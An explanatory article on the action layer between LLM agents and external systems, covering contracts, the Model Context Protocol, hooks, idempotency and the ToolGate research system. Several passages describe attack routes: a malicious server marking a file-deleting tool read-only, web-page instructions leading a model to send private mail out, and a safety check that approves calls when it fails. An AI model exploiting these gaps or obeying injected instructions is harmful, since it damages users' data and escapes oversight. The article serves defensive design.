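# Action layers for LLM agents: preconditions, postconditions, side effects and feedback in tool use

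## What an action layer does between a model's decision and its effect

An action layer is the software between a large language model and the systems that the model's decisions change. An agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task over many steps, such as searching databases, editing files, sending messages or buying things. The model itself only takes in text and produces text. When an agent books a hotel room, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and its arguments, such as `book_room(hotel="Miramar", night="14 March", guest="R. Osei")`. Ordinary code then reads the request, runs the function and contacts the hotel.

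*Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (2026) writes this conversion as F(α) = R⁻¹(A(R(α))). The function R parses the model's text α into values that a program can use, A is the program function, and R⁻¹ turns the return value back into text. The model only writes α and reads the returned text, and any effect on the hotel happens inside A.

The controller is the model in its role of choosing the next action. The action layer is the code that validates the model's calls, executes them, checks them and returns the results. The harness is the whole program around the model, including the prompts, the loop and the action layer. An external effect is a change that a call makes in a system outside the agent (much of the literature uses "side effect"), and an unintended effect is one that was not requested in the task.

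### The loop

Each turn, the controller chooses a call, and the action layer either runs it or refuses it. In the design described in *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model* (2026), the layer refuses a call by returning a block message that the model can read. It decides by fixed rules, using evidence such as the tool's declared argument types and the task's policies. If the call runs, it changes the outside state and returns a result. The harness adds this result, the observation, to the model's context, and the controller chooses again.

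The loop stops when the task is complete or when it reaches a limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) cites OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, which raises an error once a run exceeds a set number of turns. Without a limit that covers the whole feedback path, an agent can repeat the same calls indefinitely, which is more harmful if the calls make payments than if they run searches.

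Two different things come out of a call, and it helps to write them as two functions:

s′ = T(s, a)

o = O(s, a)

Here *s* is the state of everything outside the model (including the hotel's database and the network on the way to it), *a* is the tool call, *s′* is the state afterwards and *o* is the observation. The controller receives *o* but never *s′*. *ComplexMCP* (2026) accordingly treats an agent as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a decision-maker who acts on observations without direct access to the state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) draws a similar line between an agent's "epistemic state", meaning its context and accumulated information, and the "world state" that its actions have altered.

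The two equations don't require T and O to agree. Suppose the task is to book one room for 14 March. The booking site accepts the request, puts it in a queue and replies "confirmed", but the hotel sold its last room a minute earlier and the queue drops the request. The observation reports success even though there is no booking, so the controller moves on to the train tickets.

In the opposite case, the hotel records the booking, but the connection fails before the reply arrives. The action layer reports a timeout, so the observation is an error even though the booking exists. If the controller simply retries, the guest has two rooms. This timeout looks identical to one from a request that never reached the hotel, when retrying would have been right.

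One remedy is a read-back, a query for the guest's bookings at the hotel after the write. A read-back is itself a tool call with its own O, and it can miss an existing booking if the hotel's records lag by a few seconds. Another remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request.

Some tools guarantee a relationship between the two functions. In *Controlled Knowledge Engineering for Taxonomy Induction with Tool-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), an agent builds a tree of concepts, and the tool specification lists the returned value and the effect on the state in separate columns. It also guarantees that a call that returns an error commits no change to the tree, which rules out the second hotel case. Such a guarantee is much easier to keep for a data structure inside one program than for a hotel's system reached over a network.

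### Preconditions and postconditions

In 1969 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare's paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced a notation for stating what a program needs and what it should achieve. Programmers now write it as {P} C {Q}, which means that if the assertion P is true before the program C starts, Q will be true when C finishes. P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. For the booking, P might be "the room is free on 14 March and the guest has no booking" and Q might be "the guest has exactly one booking for 14 March".

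Hoare's rules let a programmer prove properties of a program from its text, without running it. Under the rule of composition, if {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q} hold, so does {P} C₁; C₂ {Q}. A search that ends with "the room is free" therefore establishes the booking's precondition, as long as nothing else changes the state in between. Another guest may book the room in that time, which is a reason to check the precondition again immediately before the call.

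Hoare also pointed out that a triple guarantees nothing about a program that fails to terminate. The lost reply is somewhat similar, since the action layer cannot determine whether C finished. The developer of an agent usually cannot see the hotel's code, let alone prove anything about it, so an action layer mostly has to test while the agent runs what Hoare meant to establish in advance.

Planning research arrived at a similar scheme from another direction. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, described a planner for a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, which got the name Shakey, as Fikes and Nilsson (1993) later recalled, because its television camera shook when it moved. STRIPS gives every action a precondition, a delete list of statements that may stop being true, and an add list of statements that become true. The operator for pushing object *k* from place *m* to place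 *n* reads:

- Precondition: the robot is at *m*, and *k* is at *m*.
- Delete list: the robot is at *m*; *k* is at *m*.
- Add list: the robot is at *n*; *k* is at *n*.

The planner carries over every other statement unchanged. This goes further than a bare postcondition, because "the guest has exactly one booking" can be true even if the agent cancelled someone else's. Add and delete lists that are meant to be complete rule out that cancellation, but only in the planner's model. Fikes and Nilsson told readers to keep the operator separate from the "action routine" that drives the motors. Applying the operator changes the model, and the add list records what the planner expects, whether or not the box moves.

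A second program, PLANEX, dealt with the difference, as Fikes (1971) described in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*. For a plan of *n* steps, PLANEX computes *n* + 1 sets of statements called kernels. Kernel *i* lists exactly what must be true for steps *i* to *n* to run and finish the task, and the last kernel states that the task is done. Before each step, PLANEX tests the kernels from the last one backwards. If the last kernel is true, it stops. If kernel *i* is the first to pass, it runs step *i*, and if none passes, it calls STRIPS for a new plan. PLANEX therefore skips steps that have become unnecessary and repeats steps that failed.

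Fikes traced an expected run in which the robot must push three boxes together using a model of the rooms that is wrong in several places. On the way to the first box, it bumps into a box missing from the model, photographs it, adds it to the model and tries again. It then finds that the first box is elsewhere, already beside the second, so PLANEX skips the push. A door recorded as open turns out to be shut. No kernel holds any longer, so STRIPS plans a detour through two other doors, and then the original plan resumes at its final step.

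PLANEX tests its kernels against the model in the computer's memory, which is only as accurate as the information from the robot's last bump or photograph. A false "confirmed" from a hotel would therefore have passed its tests too. *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* (Munson, 1971) started from the same distinction between the external world and the robot's model of it.

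The third source of the vocabulary, Meyer's *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992), concerns responsibility. It compares calling a software routine with hiring a courier in Paris. The client pays 100 francs and hands over a package of at most 5 kilograms, which the courier delivers within four hours. If the package is too heavy, the courier owes nothing. In Eiffel, Meyer's programming language, a routine states its precondition after the word `require` and its postcondition after `ensure`. A broken precondition is a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine.

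Meyer's postconditions can also refer to values from before the call, as in "one more child than the old count". The booking's postcondition needs such a value if the guest may already have a room there, because without an earlier count of bookings, an old booking can be mistaken for the new one.

The action layer tests both preconditions and postconditions, because a language model can produce a valid call in one run and an invalid one in the next, and the service it calls often belongs to another company. Meyer wanted either the caller or the called routine to check each condition, but not both, since redundant checks add code and more code means more faults. That advice suits agents poorly because it assumes a caller that a programmer can correct once and then rely on. His objection still has some force, because the action layer's tests are also code and can be wrong.

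### Open loop and closed loop

An agent can plan all its actions before running any, or it can look at the result of each step before choosing the next. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) calls the first arrangement open-loop, meaning that the whole sequence of actions depends only on the initial observation. Its examples include HuggingGPT, which fixes its full list of tasks from the user's first request. In the second, closed-loop arrangement, each action depends on the observations so far.

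*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early closed loop for language models. The model alternates between actions, which produce observations, and "thoughts", written reasoning that is added to the context and doesn't change the environment. Yao, Zhao and colleagues credited Inner Monologue, an earlier robotics system, as the first closed loop of this kind.

ReAct's results are weaker evidence for the value of observation than its reputation might suggest. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, ReAct succeeded in 71% of games and a version without thoughts in 45%. Both versions received observations after every action, so the gap measures the effect of the thoughts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes even this reading and attributes the performance to worked examples in the prompt that closely resemble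 the test problems.

The comparison between ReAct and reasoning without tools does bear on observation, and its results were mixed. ReAct did better at checking factual claims (60.9% against 56.3%) and slightly worse on questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles (27.4% against 29.4%). In a hand-checked sample from the multi-article questions, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of ReAct's. But a closed loop also makes an agent depend on what its tools return, and 23% of ReAct's failures followed a search that returned nothing useful.

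Planning again after every step also takes more computation. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, noted that many problems of execution would disappear if the robot made a new plan after every step, but they rejected the idea as too resource-intensive. A ReAct agent comes close to working this way. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, tested whether the extra computation is worthwhile, using four language models and about 3,000 questions over knowledge bases and Wikipedia. Agents that planned everything in advance and replanned only when a call failed were as accurate as agents that proceeded step by step, and used a third to a half as many tokens (the units of text that models process).

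Otani and colleagues limit the conclusion to well-defined lookup tasks, and it probably shouldn't be extended beyond them. Their tools only read data, so a wrong step wasted tokens but did no damage. The failures that triggered replanning were also easy to detect, because the tool returned no valid result. The hotel's false "confirmed" would not trigger replanning, so the agent would go on to buy the train tickets.

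### Kinds of effect

How much an action layer should check a call depends on how hard it would be to correct a mistake. *Revisable by Design* sorts actions into four classes, and other recent schemes are close variants.

| Class | Test | Hotel example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The call leaves the state as it was | Look up free rooms |
| Reversible | A second action restores the earlier state exactly | Tick a box on an unsent form, then clear it |
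| Repairable at a cost | A later action leads to an acceptable state, though not the original one | Cancel a booking and pay the fee |
| Irreversible | No repair exists, or it costs too much | Send the guest's passport scan to a stranger |

The paper's name for the first class is "idempotent", a word most engineers reserve for operations that have the same effect whether they run once or several times. The third class comes from database research on sagas, which are long transactions in which a compensating action can make up for an earlier step.

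A call's mechanism doesn't reliably indicate its class. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) counts it as destructive because the recipients have read it. The class also depends on the arguments. A `book_room` call is repairable at a flexible rate but may be irreversible at a non-refundable one.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exactly reversing an action: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. In their file experiments, when somebody had edited a file after the agent, restoring the agent's saved copy brought back the original bytes but erased the later edit. A merge procedure removed the agent's change and kept the later edit when the two were in separate paragraphs, but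 did not undo the change when they overlapped.

People also disagree about which class a tool belongs in. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 real tools on a five-class scale, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 resulting ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were more severe. Part of the difference came from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it, which a tool's definition does not specify. An interface that offers "undo" for everything hides this uncertainty from the user. In *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical programs, the rollback dialog instead marks the effects that the system cannot repair automatically.

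### What to ask of an action layer

Action layers differ a great deal in design, but five questions apply to all of them:

- What does it check? It might be the form of the arguments, whether the room is free, whether exactly one booking exists afterwards, or whether anything else changed.
- When does the check run: before the call, after it, or only at the end of the task?
- Who performs it? The model can check its own work, but so can the action layer, the outside service or a person.
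- Against what evidence? A reply of "confirmed" is weaker than a read-back, and a read-back can be weaker than direct inspection of the database.
- What happens if the check fails? Blocking the call is an option only beforehand. Afterwards the choices are to retry, to compensate, to ask somebody or to stop, and a retry is safe only if the first attempt had no effect or the service can recognise the repeat.

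## The Model Context Protocol: one tool call from request to result

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for the messages between an agent's program and the programs that offer it tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published it in November 2024. A hotel group can write one MCP server, and any agent program that follows the protocol can use it without custom code. By July 2026, developers were downloading the protocol's software libraries more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

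Each version is named after its date. Version 2026-07-28 is current as of December 2026, and the roadmap of the Model Context Protocol (2026) sets the next release for 30 March 2027. Installed programs switch to a new version at different times. The official TypeScript library keeps the 2025 message format unless a developer opts in to the new one, as the Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* explains.

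The protocol splits the action layer between a client, which belongs to the harness, and a server, which runs the tools. The two often have different owners. The client can consult the user and refuse a call, while the server validates the arguments and contacts the hotel's database.

### Listing the tools

The client begins with a `tools/list` request. In shortened form, a hotel server might return this definition:

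```json
{"name": "book_room",
 "description": "Book one room for one night",
 "inputSchema": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "hotel":    {"enum": ["miramar", "bellavista"]},
     "night":    {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
     "guest_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^G-[0-9]{4}$"}},
   "required": ["hotel", "night", "guest_id"],
   "additionalProperties": false},
 "annotations": {"destructiveHint": false}}
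```

The `inputSchema` uses JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing the structure of data. This schema requires all three arguments and restricts `hotel` to two names, `night` to a date and `guest_id` to "G-" followed by four digits. The line `"additionalProperties": false` forbids extra arguments. Without it, a call with a misspelt name for an optional argument would pass validation, and the server would probably ignore that argument.

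Since July, a schema may use any keyword in the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). It can, for example, require either an ID or a name. But validators don't necessarily enforce every keyword. In that edition, `format` only describes the data by default, so a validator may accept "next Tuesday" as a `night` unless the developer turns on format checking.

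*Tools* (2026), the Model Context Protocol specification's chapter on tool calls, lets a server vary the list of tools with the user's credentials. A server could therefore hide `book_room` from a guest who may only search. The client may cache the list for a period set by the server, five minutes in the chapter's example.

The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) forbids servers to infer anything from earlier requests, even on the same connection. This lets any copy of a server answer any request (Model Context Protocol maintainers, 2026). If a booking takes several calls, the server returns an identifier for the unfinished booking, such as `hold_81`, and the model has to copy it into the next call. The server should check on each call that the user is allowed to use that identifier, because someone without permission could also know it.

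### From the model's text to a valid request

The client places the tool definitions in the model's context, and the model writes a tool name and arguments. An unconstrained model can omit a bracket or add a field that the tool definition doesn't include. Many model providers prevent these errors with constrained decoding.

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability *p*(*t* | *x*) to every token *t* in its vocabulary, given the text *x* so far. A constrained decoder first converts the schema into a grammar. At each step it works out V(*x*), the set of tokens that could still lead to a valid output, and then samples from

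p′(t | x) = p(t | x) / Σ p(u | x), summed over all u in V(x), if t is in V(x)

p′(t | x) = 0 otherwise.

After the text `"hotel": "`, only tokens that start or continue "miramar" or "bellavista" have a nonzero probability. The finished arguments are guaranteed to fit the schema if the model doesn't reach its length limit before completing them and the decoder supports every keyword in the schema. Many decoders support only some schema keywords.

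The method guarantees only the form of the arguments. Suppose the guest, R. Osei, has the identifier `G-2219` and wants a room on 14 March 2027. The wrong date `2028-03-14` also fits the schema, as does `G-2291`, which belongs to another customer. Constraints can also hide a misunderstanding. If the user asks for the Hotel Splendide, which isn't on the list, a decoder that has already started the `hotel` argument can only produce one of the two listed names. An unconstrained model might have written "splendide", which the validator would have rejected.

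The client then sends the call:

```json
{"id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "book_room",
   "arguments": {"hotel": "miramar", "night": "2027-03-14",
                 "guest_id": "G-2219"}}}
```

The server must validate the arguments even if the model provider has already done so, because it cannot check how the client produced them. It can also apply rules that the schema lacks. A rule that the night must be in the future would catch `2026-03-14` in December 2026, but not `2028-03-14`. If guests may book only for themselves, comparing the identifier with the user's login would catch `G-2291`. That check would miss the error if the user is a travel agent who may book for any customer. The input schema cannot express the condition that the room is free, because that depends on the state of the world.

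### Annotations and approval

A user may easily spot a wrong year that passes every automatic test. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that the client show the arguments before it sends them. Both are marked "SHOULD" in the specification, so a client that approves everything automatically can still conform. Approval also catches only the errors that a user can recognise from what the dialog shows. Most people would notice the year 2028, but few would recognise `G-2291` as somebody else's number unless the client looked up the name.

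Asking about every call would soon teach users to click "yes" without reading. Tool annotations are meant to help the client decide when to ask. They are optional labels in the tool's definition, and the official schema of the Model Context Protocol gives four of them a default value:

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default | Possible use by a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | If true, skip the confirmation |
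| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes; if false, it only adds | true | If true, show a warning |
| `idempotentHint` | A repeat with the same arguments has no further effect | false | If true, retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | true | If true, examine the output for untrusted content |

By default, a client should treat a tool without annotations as one that may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. In a March blog post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) reported that many servers omit the annotations and that clients differ in how strictly they apply these defaults.

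The server's author writes the annotations, and the protocol doesn't check them against the tool's code. A malicious author can publish a tool that deletes a user's files and mark it `readOnlyHint: true`, and a client that relies on the label will skip the confirmation dialog that might have prevented the deletion. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what use a client could make of a flag it can't trust. Basil Hosmer, another reviewer, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The specification calls the annotations hints and says clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The Model Context Protocol post acknowledges that most clients trust any server the user has chosen to install.

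Even accurate annotations have limits. A booking only adds a record, so the hotel may fairly set `destructiveHint: false`, even if the room is non-refundable. An annotation also describes the whole tool, but the harm from a mistake can depend on the arguments and on the other tools in use. A tool that searches email is fairly harmless on its own but dangerous in a session that also has tools for reading web pages and sending messages. Instructions hidden in a web page could then lead the model to find private mail and send it to an attacker. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication the "lethal trifecta".

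The hotel's server can request a confirmation of its own, which makes sense because it has the price. It returns a result with the type `input_required` and a question, such as whether the guest accepts a non-refundable rate of €180. The client asks the user, then sends the original call again with the answer and a new request ID. Supabase, a database company, told the Model Context Protocol maintainers that it wants to use this mechanism to confirm queries that would delete data.

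### Results and errors

If the booking succeeds, the reply looks like this:

```json
{"id": 2, "result": {"resultType": "complete",
   "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Room booked: B-7781"}],
   "structuredContent": {"booking_id": "B-7781",
                         "status": "confirmed"},
   "isError": false}}
```

The `content` field usually carries text for the model, and `structuredContent` holds data that a program can process. A tool may declare an `outputSchema` for this data, which might require a `booking_id` and a `status` of either "confirmed" or "full". The server must then return data that match the schema, and the client should check that they do. This check catches a server update that renames `booking_id`, but it doesn't catch a status of "confirmed" when no booking was made.

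The `content` and `structuredContent` fields can also contain conflicting information. The Model Context Protocol roadmap includes a plan to redesign the result because having both fields has confused developers and led to incompatible implementations. If a client validates `structuredContent` but shows the model only `content`, the validation doesn't cover what the model reads.

A failed call can produce either of two kinds of error. A protocol error means that the request itself was faulty or the server broke down:

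```json
{"id": 2, "error": {"code": -32602,
                    "message": "Unknown tool: book_rooms"}}
```

A tool error arrives inside an ordinary result, with `isError` set to true:

```json
{"id": 2, "result": {"resultType": "complete",
   "content": [{"type": "text",
     "text": "Invalid night: must be in the future. Today is 2026-12-05."}],
   "isError": true}}
```

Clients should pass tool errors to the model, which can often correct the call. They may also pass on protocol errors, but the model is less likely to be able to fix those. Under the Model Context Protocol schema, servers should report a tool's own failures as tool errors, because the model might otherwise never receive them. The schema treats a missing `isError` as false, so a server whose developer forgot the field would report a failed booking as a success.

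Timeouts fit neither category. When the client gives up waiting, the error comes from its own code, and the Model Context Protocol overview warns developers not to present it as a reply from the server. The July version also removed the ability to resume an interrupted reply. The client must send the call again with a new request ID, so the server can't use the ID to match both requests to the same booking. Unless the tool's arguments include an idempotency key or the hotel checks for duplicates, the hotel may book two rooms for R. Osei.

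### What the host program adds

MCP standardises the messages, but the program that contains the model makes most decisions about whether to send them. Coding agents often let users add their own checks, which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, calls hooks. A `PreToolUse` hook is a command that receives the tool's name and arguments before the call, and can allow the call, deny it or refer it to the user. With such a hook, a travel company could compare `night` with the guest's flights and block a call that gives the year as 2028. A `PostToolUse` hook runs after the tool has finished, so it can run a test and report the result to the model, but it cannot prevent the tool's effects.

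A hook is code and can fail, so a developer has to decide what happens to the tool call when it does. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, found that an optional safety check in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, wrongly approves calls when it fails. The check uses a second model to judge whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. If that model can't be reached, returns nothing or returns text that the program can't parse, the check approves the call. Five of its six possible outcomes lead to approval. Two later safeguards would have blocked the call if the check had reported its failure, but it returns an ordinary "allow".

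Developers can also build the checks into the tool itself. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers this in its Think framework for agents. A plain tool there consists of a description, a schema and a function. Cloudflare's *Actions* adds stored results, approvals and permissions for tools with external effects. The main example is a refund:

```
refundOrder: action({
  inputSchema: { orderId: string,
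                 amountCents: positive integer },
  permissions: ["billing:refund"],
  approval: amountCents > 10000,
  idempotencyKey: "refund:" + orderId,
  execute: refund(orderId, amountCents)
})
```

This shortened version combines features that the documentation introduces separately, and its approval limit of 10,000 cents is invented. The schema accepts any positive amount, including one larger than the order total, so `refund` itself has to check the amount against that total.

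Permissions limit what the agent may do in a given turn. If the developer grants a customer's session only `billing:read`, a call to `refundOrder` returns an authorisation error and `execute` never runs. But every turn has full permission unless the developer restricts it.

Approval can depend on the call's arguments, as it does here, but an MCP annotation can't. The agent can wait for an answer, or Cloudflare can store the call and end the turn, then resume when somebody approves it, perhaps days later. The order may have changed by then, so `execute` should check its preconditions again.

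Cloudflare stores results in a ledger. It writes a "pending" row under the idempotency key before `execute` runs and records the result afterwards. If the same key arrives again, the agent gets the stored result and no second refund goes out. A key made from the order number alone would also block a legitimate second refund on the same order, because the ledger would return the result of the first.

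The ledger can still allow an action to be repeated after a failure. If the program crashes during `execute`, the row stays pending. For five minutes, a repeated call returns an error that discourages the model from retrying blindly. After that, Cloudflare runs an action with an explicit key again, assuming that its developer has made repetition safe. If `execute` throws an error or exceeds its 30-second limit, Cloudflare deletes the row so that the agent can retry at once. If the payment company issued the refund but its reply got lost, the retry would issue another unless `refund` also sends a key that the payment company recognises. Cloudflare promises "at most once on the happy path", which is accurate but doesn't cover a lost reply.

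### How often programs check

Weng and colleagues' October 2026 study gives an idea of how common such checks are. They examined 40 open-source agents, including Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and Cline, each with more than 5,000 stars on GitHub. In the agents' 13.4 million lines of code, written in four programming languages, they found 496 "call sites", places where a program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply.

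The contracts in the study specify conditions on the call to the model, whereas a tool contract specifies conditions on the call to the tool. The two can overlap. For example, a check that the model chose one of the tools offered is both a postcondition of the model's reply and a precondition of the tool call.

Weng and colleagues sorted the 5,017 constraints that they found in the code into three levels of assurance:

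- **Stated in the prompt (about 22%).** The program asks the model to comply and never verifies that it did. A model error or an injected instruction can break the constraint.
- **Checked in code (70.5%).** The program tests the value, and rejects or repairs it if it fails. Only a bug in the test can let a violation through.
- **Impossible by construction (7.6%).** The model lacks the means to break the constraint, for example because the program never gives it the tool.

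After the model replies, code checks make up 97% of constraints. Within the request to the model, 67% of constraints exist only as instructions. Some of these require judgement, such as an instruction to reason carefully, but 268 concern form, which code could check. For example, TradingAgents, a financial analysis program, tells its model to choose at most eight indicators by their exact names, but then checks only whether the reply contains a tool call.

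Leaving a tool off the list does not by itself make a call to it "impossible by construction". In one of the study's tests, JARVIS, a general-purpose agent, gave its model an empty list of candidate tools. In all five runs, the model named a tool from elsewhere in the program's catalogue, and JARVIS accepted the choice. An MCP server that hides `book_room` from some users must therefore also reject their calls to it.

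To judge whether the existing checks were enough, Weng and colleagues used AI agents to describe what each call site had to achieve, and other agents to derive the necessary constraints from that description without seeing the code. Human reviewers checked the work. The programs fully met 37% of the resulting 2,699 constraints. Although 82% of call sites had code checks both before and after the model call, only 5.3% met every constraint. The checks that fell short usually tested form when the program needed them to test meaning, much like a schema that accepts any date.

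These percentages depend on what the agents and reviewers considered necessary, and most of the unmet constraints posed no danger. Of the 1,697 unmet constraints, Weng and colleagues judged that 114 could contribute to a chain of events ending in harm, and grouped these into 60 mechanisms. They got 38 of the 60 to fail in tests, most of which used one model, DeepSeek's V4 Flash. Small code changes stopped the original attack or error in all 38 and fully fixed 23. Of the 22 mechanisms that never failed, 15 held because the model or its provider's safety filter refused to produce the harmful value, so a developer who switches to another model could lose that protection without changing any code.

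## ToolGate: a precondition and a postcondition for each tool

ToolGate (Liu, Peng and colleagues, January 2026) is a research system that gives each tool a contract in the form of a Hoare triple, which the action layer tests against a store of trusted facts. The contract adds conditions that an MCP input schema can't express, such as that the hotel has a free room.

### The store and the contract

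The store *S* is a set of entries (*k*, *v*, σ), each with a key, a value and a type. Partway through the hotel task it might hold:

```
hotel       miramar       HotelID
night       2027-03-14    Date
guest_id    G-2219        GuestID
room_free   true          Boolean
```

The action layer first fills the store from the user's request and the conversation so far. After that, new entries can only come from tool results that have passed a check. The model can read a summary of the store but cannot write to the store, so it cannot add an invented booking number. The initial entries are not checked in this way. If the layer misreads the year in the request as 2028, every later test will use the wrong year.

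The contract of a tool *t* is {P} *t* {Q}. The precondition P takes the store and returns true or false. The postcondition Q takes the store from before the call and the value *r* that the tool returned. In Hoare logic, by contrast, the postcondition describes the state after the program has run.

A contract for `book_room` could look like this:

```
P(S):     S contains hotel, night and guest_id, with the right types
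          S[room_free] = true
          S contains no booking_id

Q(S, r):  r.status = "confirmed"
          r.booking_id has the hotel's format
          r.hotel = S[hotel]
          r.night = S[night]
          r.guest_id = S[guest_id]

Update:   add (booking_id, r.booking_id, BookingID) to S
```

The entry `room_free` comes from an earlier search, so it may be out of date when the layer tests P, as may PLANEX's model of the rooms. Contracts can express a rule that spans several calls, such as a budget for the whole trip, only if they keep a running total in the store.

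### From a request to an updated store

Under MCP, the model names the tool it wants. A ToolGate model instead describes what it needs, and the action layer picks the tool. An embedding model, which turns text into vectors, finds the ten tools whose documentation best matches the need. A second small model ranks these candidates and gives each a probability p_rank(*t*). The layer then removes every tool whose precondition fails and rescales the rest:

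p\*(t) = p_rank(t) · 1[S ⊨ P_t] / Σ p_rank(t′) · 1[S ⊨ P_t′], summed over all candidates t′

The expression S ⊨ P_t means that the precondition of *t* is true of the store, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose the ranking model returns three candidates for the hotel task:

| Candidate | p_rank | Does the precondition hold? | p\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| `change_booking` | 0.5 | No, the store has no `booking_id` | 0 |
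| `book_room` | 0.3 | Yes | 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 |
| `hold_room` | 0.2 | Yes | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 |

The layer draws a tool from the new distribution, so it would place a temporary hold in 40% of cases even though the user asked for a booking. The filter removes tools that cannot run yet, but the choice among the others still depends on the ranking model. If no tool's precondition is met, the denominator is zero and the task fails.

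After the tool runs, the layer accepts the result if it is well formed and Q(S, r) is true. The store then changes as follows:

S_{k+1} = Update_t(S_k, r) if the layer accepts r

S_{k+1} = S_k otherwise.

An accepted result also goes into the model's context. The layer discards a rejected one.

On MCP-Universe, one of the two benchmarks in the paper, the contracts rejected 29.4% of tool requests. Preconditions stopped 17.6% before they ran, and postconditions rejected the results of another 11.8%. Liu and colleagues attribute almost half of the precondition rejections to invented values, such as file IDs that don't exist. Their pseudocode doesn't show how a precondition could catch these values, because it tests P before generating the arguments.

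For a booking, it matters whether a wrong argument is caught before or after the call. If the arguments contain `G-2291`, another customer's number, a precondition that checks only the store will pass. The postcondition will fail when the hotel's reply repeats the wrong number, but by then the hotel has booked a room for the other customer. Comparing the arguments with the store before the call would prevent this.

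### Results

The experiments used four models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) and two benchmarks. The first, ToolBench, draws on more than 16,000 web APIs. Its G1 tasks need a single tool, and its G2 and G3 tasks need several. The second, *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025), connects agents to 11 working MCP servers and has 231 tasks in six subject areas. ToolGate's tests used 118 of these tasks, from three of the areas.

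The baselines included ReAct and several methods that search through possible sequences of calls. The strongest was ToolChain\*, which uses A\*, a standard algorithm for finding a cheap path. With GPT-5.2, the percentages of tasks completed were:

| Tasks | ReAct | ToolChain\* | ToolGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G1 | 63.5 | 82.8 | 85.5 |
| ToolBench G2 | 65.0 | 90.5 | 93.0 |
| ToolBench G3 | 58.3 | 88.5 | 91.8 |
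| MCP-Universe, location | 18.9 | 30.0 | 35.5 |
| MCP-Universe, repositories | 24.2 | 39.4 | 45.5 |
| MCP-Universe, finance | 65.0 | 85.0 | 90.0 |

The methods ranked in the same order in every row with the other three models. ToolGate's lead over ReAct is large, but ToolChain\* is the fairer comparison because it also explores alternatives when a call goes badly. ToolGate beat ToolChain\* by 2.5 to 4.3 points on ToolBench, depending on the model and task group. The gains on MCP-Universe look larger but come from few tasks. With GPT-5.2, the lead is two of the 33 repository tasks and two of the 40 finance tasks.

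ToolGate does less well on ToolBench's second measure, Win Rate. A language model compares each solution with one from a ReAct agent and picks the better one. On G3 tasks, ToolGate scored lower than ToolChain\* with two of the four models, and with DeepSeek V3.2 the gap was 7.5 points.

ToolBench's Pass Rate, which supplies the first three rows of the table, also relies on a language model as judge. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found serious faults in the original version. In one run of 200 tasks, the judge decided that 17 answers had solved their task, but the pass rate was 50.5%, mainly because the judge called 68 tasks unsolvable and the scoring rules counted every unsolvable task as a pass. A better judge would reduce such errors but would still grade the agent's answer without checking what the calls had changed.

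The ablations, which remove one part of the system at a time, are more informative about the contracts. These are the average success rates on the MCP-Universe tasks:

| Version | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 36.0 | 25.6 |
| ToolGate's tool retrieval without contracts | 37.6 | 27.2 |
| Retrieval and preconditions | 46.2 | 30.9 |
| ToolChain\* | 51.5 | 34.2 |
| Retrieval and postconditions | 52.5 | 34.5 |
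| Full ToolGate | 57.0 | 38.0 |

Retrieval alone adds only 1.6 points to ReAct with either model, so most of ToolGate's advantage comes from the contracts. Postconditions help more than preconditions.

The reason postconditions help so much is less clear. In the pseudocode, a failed postcondition makes the layer try the next candidate tool. Without postconditions, the layer always accepts the first result, so the ablation removes the second attempt along with the check. More than half of the postcondition rejections were of empty results. Simply trying another tool whenever a result is empty might have achieved much of the same gain, but the experiments didn't test this.

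### What the guarantee covers

Liu and colleagues sketch a proof that every run of ToolGate is safe if all the contracts are sound and the initial store is consistent. A sound contract, in their definition, is one whose accepted results leave the store consistent and correctly typed. A step is safe if the following holds:

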